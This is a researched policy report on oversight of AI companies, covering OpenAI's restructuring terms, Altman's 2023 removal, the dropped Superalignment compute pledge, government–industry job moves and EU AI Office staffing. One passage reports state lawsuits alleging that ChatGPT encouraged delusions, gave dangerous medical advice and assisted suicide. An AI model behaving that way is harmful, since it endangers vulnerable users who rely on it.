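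Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. Her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. The following April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, although it accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), credited talks with the two attorneys general for several changes to the plan. Elon Musk was also suing to stop the conversion, so the states may not deserve all the credit.

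The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It controls the corporation through a separate class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint every director however small its financial stake becomes.

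In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had given up hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors' profits had previously been capped, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. How much the nonprofit lost depends on how likely investors' profits were to exceed the cap, which nobody knows.

### The terms

Jennings included her conditions in a formal statement that she did not object to the deal. The California Department of Justice (2025) put its terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

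| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Which state can enforce it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Both | In California's version, while the Foundation holds its Class N shares |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Both | No end date |
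| Releases | The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model, even one within the company's own risk limits | Both | No end date |
| Separate directors | At least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | Both | Due by 28 October 2026 |
| Notice | The Foundation gives 21 days' warning before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission, a cut in its own rights, or a headquarters move out of California | California | No end date |
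| Notice | OpenAI gives advance warning of significant governance changes | Delaware | No end date |
| Monitoring | Senior executives meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and Foundation directors are available twice a year | California | No end date |
| Reports | The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | California | No end date |

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the safety committee's power as a veto over new models. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a Foundation director but not a company director. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, including anything they get on safety.

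The other seven Foundation directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also joined the company's board. If the Foundation wanted to overrule the company, most of its directors would be overruling a board they also sit on. Adding the promised second director who serves only on the Foundation's board would help a little. On an undated page, OpenAI names only Kolter as serving exclusively on that board and puts the second director's move in the future. Because the page is undated, it is unclear whether the company met the October 2026 deadline.

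Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had already argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

California's terms also let the Foundation give up control. The promise lasts only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the Foundation's board may decide to surrender them. The attorney general would probably have to get 21 days' notice, since the surrender would change who controls the company. The 21 days start only when OpenAI has handed over all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the attorney general has no veto, and would have to persuade a judge that the Foundation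 was violating its charitable purpose to stop the surrender. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics considered the deal full of loopholes.

### Enforcement after the deal

California would take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Its memorandum sets no fine, so the attorney general would probably ask for an order making OpenAI comply. Delaware's announcement doesn't specify a court or a penalty, but Jennings could use her general powers over charities. Employees, customers and the public are not parties to California's memorandum, so they probably cannot enforce it.

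The attorneys general had more bargaining power before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed them not to object and had investors waiting. Now they have to sue to enforce its promises. California made its approval conditional on the accuracy of OpenAI's information, so a serious falsehood might let the attorney general challenge the whole restructuring. But a judge would probably be reluctant to undo it years later, after investors had put in money relying on it.

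California's memorandum also excludes any understanding, "oral or otherwise", that is not in the text. The clause protects a new attorney general from claims about what a predecessor privately accepted, but it also stops the state from relying on private assurances from OpenAI.

Enforcing these promises still requires institutional memory. In the memorandum, OpenAI promises the safety committee an approval right "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so in ten years someone may have to prove what the practice was in October 2025. OpenAI had to give California a copy of the contract that sets out the approval right, which should help if the contract is more specific than the memorandum.

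A future attorney general could also release OpenAI from the memorandum, which the two parties can end by written consent without a judge's approval. Musk, by contrast, needed a judge's permission to change his settlement with the SEC, and a judge stopped the FTC from cancelling its order against TikTok.

California also has economic reasons to avoid a fight. In the same memorandum, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in the state, and according to the preamble, the company provides thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. An elected official might hesitate to put these at risk.

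It is unclear whether either attorney general has invoked any of the terms. A lawsuit would be public, but OpenAI can send notices and hold the required meetings in private, so an attorney general could win a concession without the public knowing.

### Two enforcers until 2031

Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Bonta after Bonta's predecessor left to join President Biden's cabinet in March 2021, and voters elected Bonta to a full term in 2022, according to State AG Report's *2026 Elections Directory* (2026). He won again in November 2026, according to Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). His new term runs until January 2031, when California's two-term limit will require him to leave office.

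Jennings sought a third four-year term (WHYY, *Delaware election 2026*, 2026) and won it with about 64 percent of the vote. Her party kept every statewide office (Byrne, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*, 2026). Her term also runs until January 2031, and Delaware has no term limit for the post. She took office on 1 January 2019, so, contrary to the usual pattern, she has been attorney general for at least as long as Altman has been chief executive of OpenAI.

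Jennings and Bonta are not typical, but state attorneys general do seem to stay in office longer than federal agency heads. Thirty states elected attorneys general in November 2026, and 17 of the 19 incumbents who ran won. Of the 30 people who won those offices in 2022, 16 will still hold them in early 2027. Most of the others reached a term limit or left for another office. If attorneys general leave at a constant rate, then exp(−4/m) = 16/30, and the mean tenure m is 6.4 years, compared with the 2.5 years assumed earlier for federal agency heads. This estimate is rough because it uses data from a single four-year period.

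### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The nonprofit had used its power over the company at least once before the restructuring. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors voted to remove Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Altman had no special voting rights that could have stopped them.

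Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Sutskever signed it too. If they had left, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI but would have had hardly anyone to do the work.

On 21 November the four directors agreed to bring Altman back under a new board. Only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

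Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because investors were about to buy some of their stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many may also have trusted him, or resented the directors' refusal to explain themselves. The letter doesn't show which reason mattered most. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

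A chief executive can therefore be hard to remove even if he or she holds no supervoting shares. Altman's protection is less reliable than Musk's, though, because he could lose his job if staff and investors turned against him. SpaceX's charter would keep Musk in office even if every employee wanted him gone.

Altman received no shares in the 2025 restructuring and has no special votes. He has one of the eight votes on the Foundation's board, so the other directors could still force him out. However, six of those seven joined when he returned or later. None of the six has tried to remove him before, though they may still be independent.

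A board that tried again to dismiss Sam Altman would probably face at least as much pressure as in 2023. Employees now hold ordinary shares that could lose value if he left. Microsoft owns more than a quarter of the company, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Neither state's terms make it easier to dismiss a chief executive.

### A fifth of the computing power

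In July 2023, four months before Altman's removal, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

Those three words made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had C units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its total every year. By July 2027 it would have 16C, but the pledge would cover only 0.2C, or 1.25 percent of the total. OpenAI did not explain how it would count the 20 percent, and there was no outside body to check.

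Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

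If these accounts are right, the shortage came before the resignations and probably contributed to them, so turnover did not cause OpenAI to miss its target. Altman was chief executive both when OpenAI made the promise and when the team ran short. As with Anthropic's commitment to pause, having the same leader did not ensure that the company kept its promise. But Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons, while OpenAI dissolved the team without accounting for the computing power the team had used.

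The resignations made the promise harder to revive, since the people with the most reason to insist on it had gone. Another co-founder, John Schulman, took over the alignment work and left for Anthropic three months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term AI safety had left. That October, OpenAI closed a team that advised on its readiness for advanced AI. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, created in 2024, according to Platformer. Alignment research continued elsewhere in the company.

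OpenAI created the board's safety committee later in May 2024. Altman was an original member but left that September, when Kolter became chair. The committee can stop a dangerous model, but it doesn't do the long-term research that the computing power was meant for.

The attorneys general did not revive the computing pledge, but California obtained a commitment that could partly replace it. The company must give the Foundation free access to its research, models and employees when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this right to support safety research, but its directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, would have to choose to do so.

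When OpenAI restructured, Taylor also announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which covers ways to reduce AI's risks. He gave no deadline and did not say how much would go to each. The commitment is not in California's memorandum, so to enforce it, Bonta or a successor would have to rely on general charity law, which gives directors considerable freedom over spending.

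### Other states go to court

State officials can also act against OpenAI without using the restructuring terms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

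The suits came two weeks after President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed their voluntary safety accord. The attorneys general could sue without waiting for the White House to decide whether it wanted binding rules. They still have to prove their allegations, and a judgment about ChatGPT's past behavior may do little to control the risks of later models.

The states' suit against Meta over harm to young users took 34 months to reach a court-approved settlement. If the cases against OpenAI take as long, they will end in August 2029, seven months after the next president takes office. Attorneys general who won four-year terms in November 2026 will be in office until about January 2031, so the change of president won't remove them while the cases are pending.

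Some of the officials who filed the suits may leave sooner, since 13 of the 30 states that voted in November elected someone new. Their successors could drop the cases, as a new federal chair could. But the suits don't all depend on one election. In a November 2026 notice, Crowell & Moring, the law firm that published *Key Takeaways to the State Attorneys General*, predicts more state enforcement in 2027, including on AI.

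## People who move between AI companies and government

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI testing centre, is now Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. People also move from AI companies and investment firms into government. Most senior US officials leave within a few years, so they have reason to think about their next job while they oversee companies that might offer them one.

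| Person | In government | In the AI industry | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the testing centre, February 2024 to February 2025 | Now at Anthropic | Limits on representing Anthropic to the government |
| David Sacks | White House AI adviser, January 2025 to March 2026 | Partner in an investment firm throughout | At most 130 days of government work a year |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister, October 2022 to July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft since about October 2025 | No lobbying until July 2026 |
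| George Osborne | British finance minister, 2010 to 2016 | Head of OpenAI for Countries since January 2026 | None, because the two-year limits had expired |

### From government to the companies

At the White House, Kelly had been a "driving force" behind the domestic parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. No evidence has emerged that she favoured Anthropic at the testing centre. The testing agreements she oversaw were voluntary, OpenAI signed one too, and her current job is not a lobbying post. But she took knowledge from the centre to Anthropic. Kelly, who had overseen the centre's original agreement with Anthropic, was working for the company when the centre renegotiated it in 2026. The centre still had Paul Christiano and other staff from that period, so it had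 not lost all of that knowledge.

Sunak's move is the best documented, because a British watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), published its reasoning. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) notes that he was the driving force behind the 2023 AI Safety Summit and launched Britain's AI Safety Institute. He had met Anthropic only once, at a round table in May 2023, and the government knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

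ACOBA worried more about access. Anthropic has a large interest in British policy, and officials might listen to a former prime minister more readily than to an ordinary lobbyist. For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the government for Anthropic, initiate contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government contracts. He could advise on strategy, economics and geopolitics. He said he would give his fees to charity. A separate ACOBA letter covers his job at Microsoft.

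Osborne joined OpenAI almost ten years after he left the Treasury. Reuters reported that he leads its work with governments on national AI strategies. It is implausible that he did OpenAI a favour in office, given the long gap and because the company did not exist for most of his time there. It is also implausible that Ben Bernanke did Anthropic a favour, since he left the Federal Reserve twelve years before he joined the company's trust.

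The fullest count of such moves comes from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against them. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 98 former senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry by 3 August 2026. The group searched for former officials at AI companies and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at more than 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. Two of those at OpenAI came from the Commerce Department office that subsidises chip factories.

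The group defines the industry broadly, including chipmakers, consultancies and some venture capital firms. It does not count people who served under Trump or say how many senior Biden officials there were, so readers can't calculate what share of them went into AI. Some officials had to leave when the presidency changed hands, and the group accepts that the 2025 job cuts may have pushed out senior career officials who had planned to stay.

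Hiring officials from one party can also antagonize the other. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's recruitment of former Biden staff "aggravated" Trump officials who worked on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff from Trump's first term, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). OpenAI had hired a former chief of staff to California's governor a month earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026).

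### An investor in the White House

Sacks stayed at his firm, Craft Ventures, while serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who may work no more than 130 days in any 365, or an average of two and a half days a week. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), eight Democratic and independent members of Congress explained that these employees face looser ethics rules because their service is supposed to be short. For example, private employers can keep paying them.

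The members of Congress doubted that he had kept to the 130-day limit, which they calculated he would have reached on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay within the limit. He stepped down in March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, according to a Reuters report by Bose.

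Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the person who appoints them can waive the ban if their financial interest is too small to affect their integrity. The White House gave Sacks waivers. Axios (2025) reported that he was selling his holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta. He and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* notes that these investments included Replit, which makes AI coding tools, and the defence contractor Anduril.

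Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" designed to let him profit. Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and that selling hundreds of millions of dollars of investments had cost him a lot of money.

Sacks's investments may not have changed his advice. He argued for a single national framework instead of differing state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws the administration considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the measure. An adviser who owned no shares but believed that state rules would slow American companies could have recommended the same thing. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who lobbied against Sacks's policies,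 told NPR that he was more worried about Sacks's judgment than his conflicts of interest.

After leaving the job, Sacks became co-chair of the president's science and technology council. In September 2026, CBS News still called him Trump's top adviser on AI (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Two senior executives at Craft, Sacks' venture capital firm, are directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group that wants less regulation of AI, according to Hashim (2026, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*).

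### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technologists into government for limited terms. OPM's *Making Government Cool Again* describes 1,000 early-career engineers who work for agencies for two years. They can then attend a recruiting fair with the programme's partner companies. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that OPM also planned to recruit more than 100 managers from those companies, which include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia.

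Tech Force hiring has been slow. About 60 people had started work by June 2026 and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The administration pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government in 2025, Nextgov/FCW reported, so the recruits replace about one in forty. Recruits who don't find a permanent government post will leave after two years and take what they have learned with them.

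The managers can take unpaid leave from their companies instead of resigning. Many hold restricted stock units, which are promises of company shares that vest, or become the employee's, in instalments over the course of their employment. Federal law forbids anyone outside government to pay officials for their government work, so OPM asked whether these shares could keep vesting. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that they generally could. The company had awarded the shares for earlier work, under rules that also applied to other employees, so they were not pay for government service.

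In the office's example, a company awards shares in December 2024 that vest every quarter for three years, and the employee joins the government for 12 months in January 2026. If the award is worth $600,000, the employee enters government with $400,000 unvested, because four of the twelve instalments have already vested. Half of the $400,000 vests during the year of service, and the other half depends on the employee remaining with the company afterwards. If the share price rises by 10 percent when the employee starts the government job, the unvested shares gain $40,000.

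The opinion assumes that members will stay out of any matter affecting their own company. That is hard to do, because a manager from one AI company may have to help an agency choose among products that include a competitor's. The opinion also relies on OPM's statement that members will work on technical projects and not make policy. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI shares would have been "a no-go" in his time. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, would not rule out the risk of conflicts of interest.

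OPM defends the arrangement on the grounds that nearly anyone it would want to recruit from the private sector has pay of this kind, and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable".

### Two hypotheses about future employers

Researchers have two main theories of how the prospect of an industry job affects officials. According to the capture hypothesis, officials are lenient with companies that might hire them. According to the skill hypothesis, they enforce the rules more strictly, because companies want to hire people who have shown they are good at the work.

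The same job offer can encourage a government tester to be lenient or rigorous. Suppose an AI company would pay the tester $400,000 a year more than the government does, and the tester would stay for three years. If going easy on the company raises the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, leniency is worth 0.1 × 3 × $400,000, or $120,000, to the tester. If finding a serious flaw in the company's model raises the chance by the same amount, the $120,000 rewards rigour instead. Which behaviour the salary encourages depends on what the company wants from the people it hires, and the size of the salary doesn't reveal that.

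### Evidence from other regulators

In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by how much of the losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher, though there was some evidence of leniency among those based in Washington.

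*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite among patent examiners. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications. They granted roughly 13 to 18 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The extra patents appear to have been worse, since later patents cited them less often.

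Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a large collection of public CVs to track people moving in and out of US banking regulation. More people left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency, one would expect the reverse. The pattern fits what the researchers call regulatory schooling, the idea that regulators may have an incentive to produce strict or complicated rules because those rules make a former regulator's knowledge more valuable.

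Shive and Forster (2017) studied financial firms that hired former regulators. Measures of the firms' risk fell in the quarter after the hire, which suggests that the firms wanted expertise in managing risk rather than help in taking more of it without penalty. But a firm might hire a former regulator because it has already decided to be more cautious.

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Only those on SEC lawyers and patent examiners measure how officials treated companies before changing jobs. The patent evidence is stronger because it compares how the same examiner treated different firms. The SEC study mainly compares lawyers with one another, and a talented lawyer may both win more cases and get more job offers. So talent, rather than ambition as in the skill hypothesis, could explain some of the lawyers' toughness.

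The jobs of SEC lawyers and patent examiners also differ. An SEC lawyer usually leaves for a firm that defends many clients, not for the company in the case, and such a firm gains from hiring someone who wins. A patent lawyer's business depends on getting applications approved, so an examiner who approves them directly helps a future employer. Because each patent decision is small and involves judgment, a single generous one is hard to detect.

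### Applying the findings to AI testing

AI testing has something in common with both jobs. A tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards has shown the skill that AI companies need for their own safety work, and the company sees the result even if the public does not. AI testing favours the skill hypothesis more than patent examination does, because an examiner who finds a flaw in an application denies the applicant the patent, while AI companies often want to fix flaws found before release.

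Unlike the SEC lawyers, AI testers would often join the companies they had tested. Few other employers would let them work on the most capable models, and the testing centre has agreements with only a handful of companies. Many of the testers' decisions also require judgment, such as whether an ambiguous result deserves a warning or how long to keep attacking a model, so a tester could go easy on a company by stopping early.

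This matters more when the tester has more power. The US centre cannot block a model, so a lenient report currently saves a company some embarrassment and perhaps a dispute with the White House. If Congress gave a regulator the power to stop releases, a favourable judgment could be worth billions of dollars. Companies would still reward technical skill, but they would have more reason to value leniency too, so the risk of capture would grow.

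Banning people with industry experience would be a poor answer, since few people outside the companies have tested the most capable models. Christiano came to the centre with experience at OpenAI. The White House's objection to Collin Burns's past at Anthropic shows that candidates can also lose a government job because of such experience, even when it is the reason for hiring them.

### Cooling-off rules and their gaps

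A cooling-off period limits what former officials may do after they leave. US law mostly restricts contact with the government, not employment.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it forbids | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, matters they worked on | All former executive-branch employees | Trying to influence the government for someone else on the same contract, case or other specific matter | Permanently |
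| US, matters they supervised | The same people | The same, for specific matters under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| US, former department | Senior officials | Seeking official action from their old department for someone else | One year, or two for the most senior |
| US, bank examiners | The senior examiners of a particular bank | Taking paid work from that bank | One year |
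| Britain | Ministers and many civil servants | Usually lobbying the government for a new employer, sometimes more | Usually up to two years |

Under the permanent ban, Kelly should not represent Anthropic to the government over the 2024 testing agreement, but she could advise the company's negotiators as long as she did not contact any official. The ban covers only matters that involve specific parties, so an official who wrote a rule for the whole AI industry could later lobby to change it. Of the US rules in the table, only the one for bank examiners prevents someone from taking the job at all, and it does not cover AI testers.

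Officials must also stay out of matters affecting a company while they negotiate a job with it. The patent study suggests that this rule takes effect too late, since examiners favoured potential employers as well as the one that eventually hired them. An official who hopes for an offer can be lenient long before any negotiation.

Presidents have sometimes added stricter limits through an ethics pledge. Biden's pledge extended the one-year ban for senior appointees to two years, but Trump revoked the executive order that established it on his first day back in office, about two weeks before Kelly left.

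The British rules can restrict more of a person's work, as they did with Sunak, but the restrictions run from the date the official leaves government, not from the start of the new job. By October 2025, Sunak had about nine months of restrictions left. The Civil Service Commission's *Advice Letter Michael Potter Advisory Board Member UKAI* (2026) concerns a former civil servant joining the advisory board of an AI trade association. He had left government in November 2024, so his two-year lobbying ban had about eight months left when the Commission published its advice in March 2026.

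Enforcement has been weak. Barber reported in *Rishi Sunak takes on paid adviser roles at Microsoft and AI firm* that the government abolished ACOBA in 2025 after years of criticism that it was "toothless". The Civil Service Commission took over cases involving civil servants, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards those involving former ministers. The government also said that former ministers who seriously breached the rules should repay their severance payment. This is typically three months of ministerial pay, which is unlikely to deter anyone with an offer from a leading AI company.

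A cooling-off period works better against lobbying than against the loss of knowledge. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. Their clients had evidently been paying in large part for the connection. Turnover among officials therefore makes a two-year lobbying ban more effective, because many of a former official's contacts will have left before it expires. But the official's knowledge of an agency's testing methods may stay useful for longer.

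### Stricter rules, higher pay or better records

Congress could apply the bank examiners' rule to AI testers and bar them for one year from working for any company they tested in their last year in government. In the example with the $400,000 pay gap, this would remove one of the three years at the higher salary and cut the reward for leniency from $120,000 to $80,000. It would also cut the reward for rigour by $40,000, so the ban helps only if capture is the bigger problem.

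The ban would also cost every tester who wanted such a job $400,000, even those who had worked honestly. A bank examiner can join one of many other banks, but a tester who had examined models from all the leading developers would have almost nowhere to go for a year. A young engineer might refuse the government job for that reason.

Some federal officials apparently give up higher pay to avoid restrictions on what they can do after leaving government. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao studied federal payroll records and found that unusually many salaries fell just below the level at which a one-year ban on contacting a former agency begins. That ban is fairly mild. A complete ban on officials joining companies they had tested would probably deter more people.

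A narrower rule, such as one covering only senior testers and people who approve final reports, would keep most of the benefit. The government could pay their salaries during the waiting period. For a tester earning $200,000, a year's pay would cost far less than losing the skills of someone who never applies for the job.

Raising everyone's pay by $100,000 a year would also reduce the temptation, but it would only lower the reward for leniency from $120,000 to $90,000. For 50 testers, it would cost $5 million a year, a third of the US centre's funding in 2026. The better argument for higher pay is that people might stay longer, which would keep knowledge inside the agency and make the government less dependent on recruits who still own shares in the companies.

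Better records would be cheaper than either. An agency could set its test plan before seeing a model, have a second person review any decision to stop early, and record why it softened or removed a finding. It could also log job discussions between its staff and the companies. These measures should deter few recruits because they wouldn't stop anyone from changing jobs. They would also help a successor understand earlier decisions.

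Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect favouritism only because the patent office records the examiner and decision for each application. If the testing centre kept equivalent records, an inspector general with access to confidential results could compare how testers treated companies that later hired them with how they treated the rest. With so few testers, it would take years to find a pattern and the evidence might never be conclusive, but testers would know that someone could check.

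## The European AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute

In Brussels and London, a small number of politicians oversee permanent officials, who do most of the work that political appointees do in Washington. If short tenures cause trouble only because of how Americans choose their officials, Brussels and London should have less trouble.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Like the American testing centre, Britain's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models, and it needs the developers' agreement to do so.

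### Who runs the AI Office

In May 2024, the Commission chose Lucilla Sioli to lead the AI Office (Kroet, 2024, *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*). Sioli had been an EU official since 1997, five years before Musk founded SpaceX. An undated profile from the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network, *Lucilla Sioli*, lists her as the office's director.

The politicians above her changed soon after she started, when a new Commission took office in December 2024 and Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician, became responsible for technology policy. Ursula von der Leyen stayed on as Commission president, so the change was much smaller than the one in Washington seven weeks later.

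The office struggled to fill its senior posts despite having a permanent administration. Two were empty when it opened, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later reported that the office still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The Commission announced an adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, only in August 2026. The vacancies came from slow hiring rather than turnover, since nobody had left these jobs.

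### Contracts that end after six years

Sioli's career is not typical of her staff. The office hires many of its specialists as contract agents, who have fewer rights than permanent officials. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 such posts on the enforcement team for 2027, subject to budget. The contracts initially last one year and can be extended to a total of six years.

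Contract staff can generally spend no more than six years in any EU institution, although some offices and agencies offer indefinite contracts, according to the European Commission's *Administrative Assistant* (2026). An agent who reaches the limit cannot stay just by moving to another department, and most would have to win a different kind of post, such as a permanent one.

If the office hires contract agents at an even pace and all of them stay for the full six years, their time in the job at any moment is spread evenly between zero and six years. The share who will still be there T years later is (6 − T)/6, because only agents who have served less than 6 − T years will remain. For a case that lasts 4.9 years, as the FTC's suit against Meta did, the share is 18 percent, barely above the 14 percent estimated earlier for the head of an American agency. The 18 percent is an upper limit, because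 some agents will leave early.

Some of the advertised jobs exist to preserve institutional memory. Operations specialists will track the office's dealings with each AI company and flag missed deadlines, and paralegals will maintain procedure manuals. They will have the same six-year limit as everyone else on the team.

The office is also small for its task, though it has grown. It had about 100 staff in May 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Virkkunen later told the European Parliament that it had more than 140, including over 40, most with technical backgrounds, in the AI safety unit, which deals with the most capable models (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank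 Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its obligations start on different dates. The largest group covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

In September 2025 Virkkunen said she opposed delaying the act, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later, while she was still in charge of technology, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

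| Date | What applies | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that develop general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content | Added |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Delayed by 16 months |
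| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Delayed |

Turnover cannot explain this reversal, because the same commissioner and Commission president were in office before and after it. Virkkunen had said in September that technical standards and national authorities had to be ready, and the Commission's first version of the delay depended partly on whether the standards were ready. Without a delay, companies would have had to comply with the rules before anyone had settled how to show compliance. The Commission was also under pressure to cut regulation, which gave it political reasons to delay.

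The statute did make the change slow and public. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both had to approve it, which they did in June 2026. The EU published the final text on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, according to Cooley. If the negotiations had run two weeks longer, the original rules would have taken effect. President Trump, by contrast, cancelled Biden's executive order on AI by signing another order.

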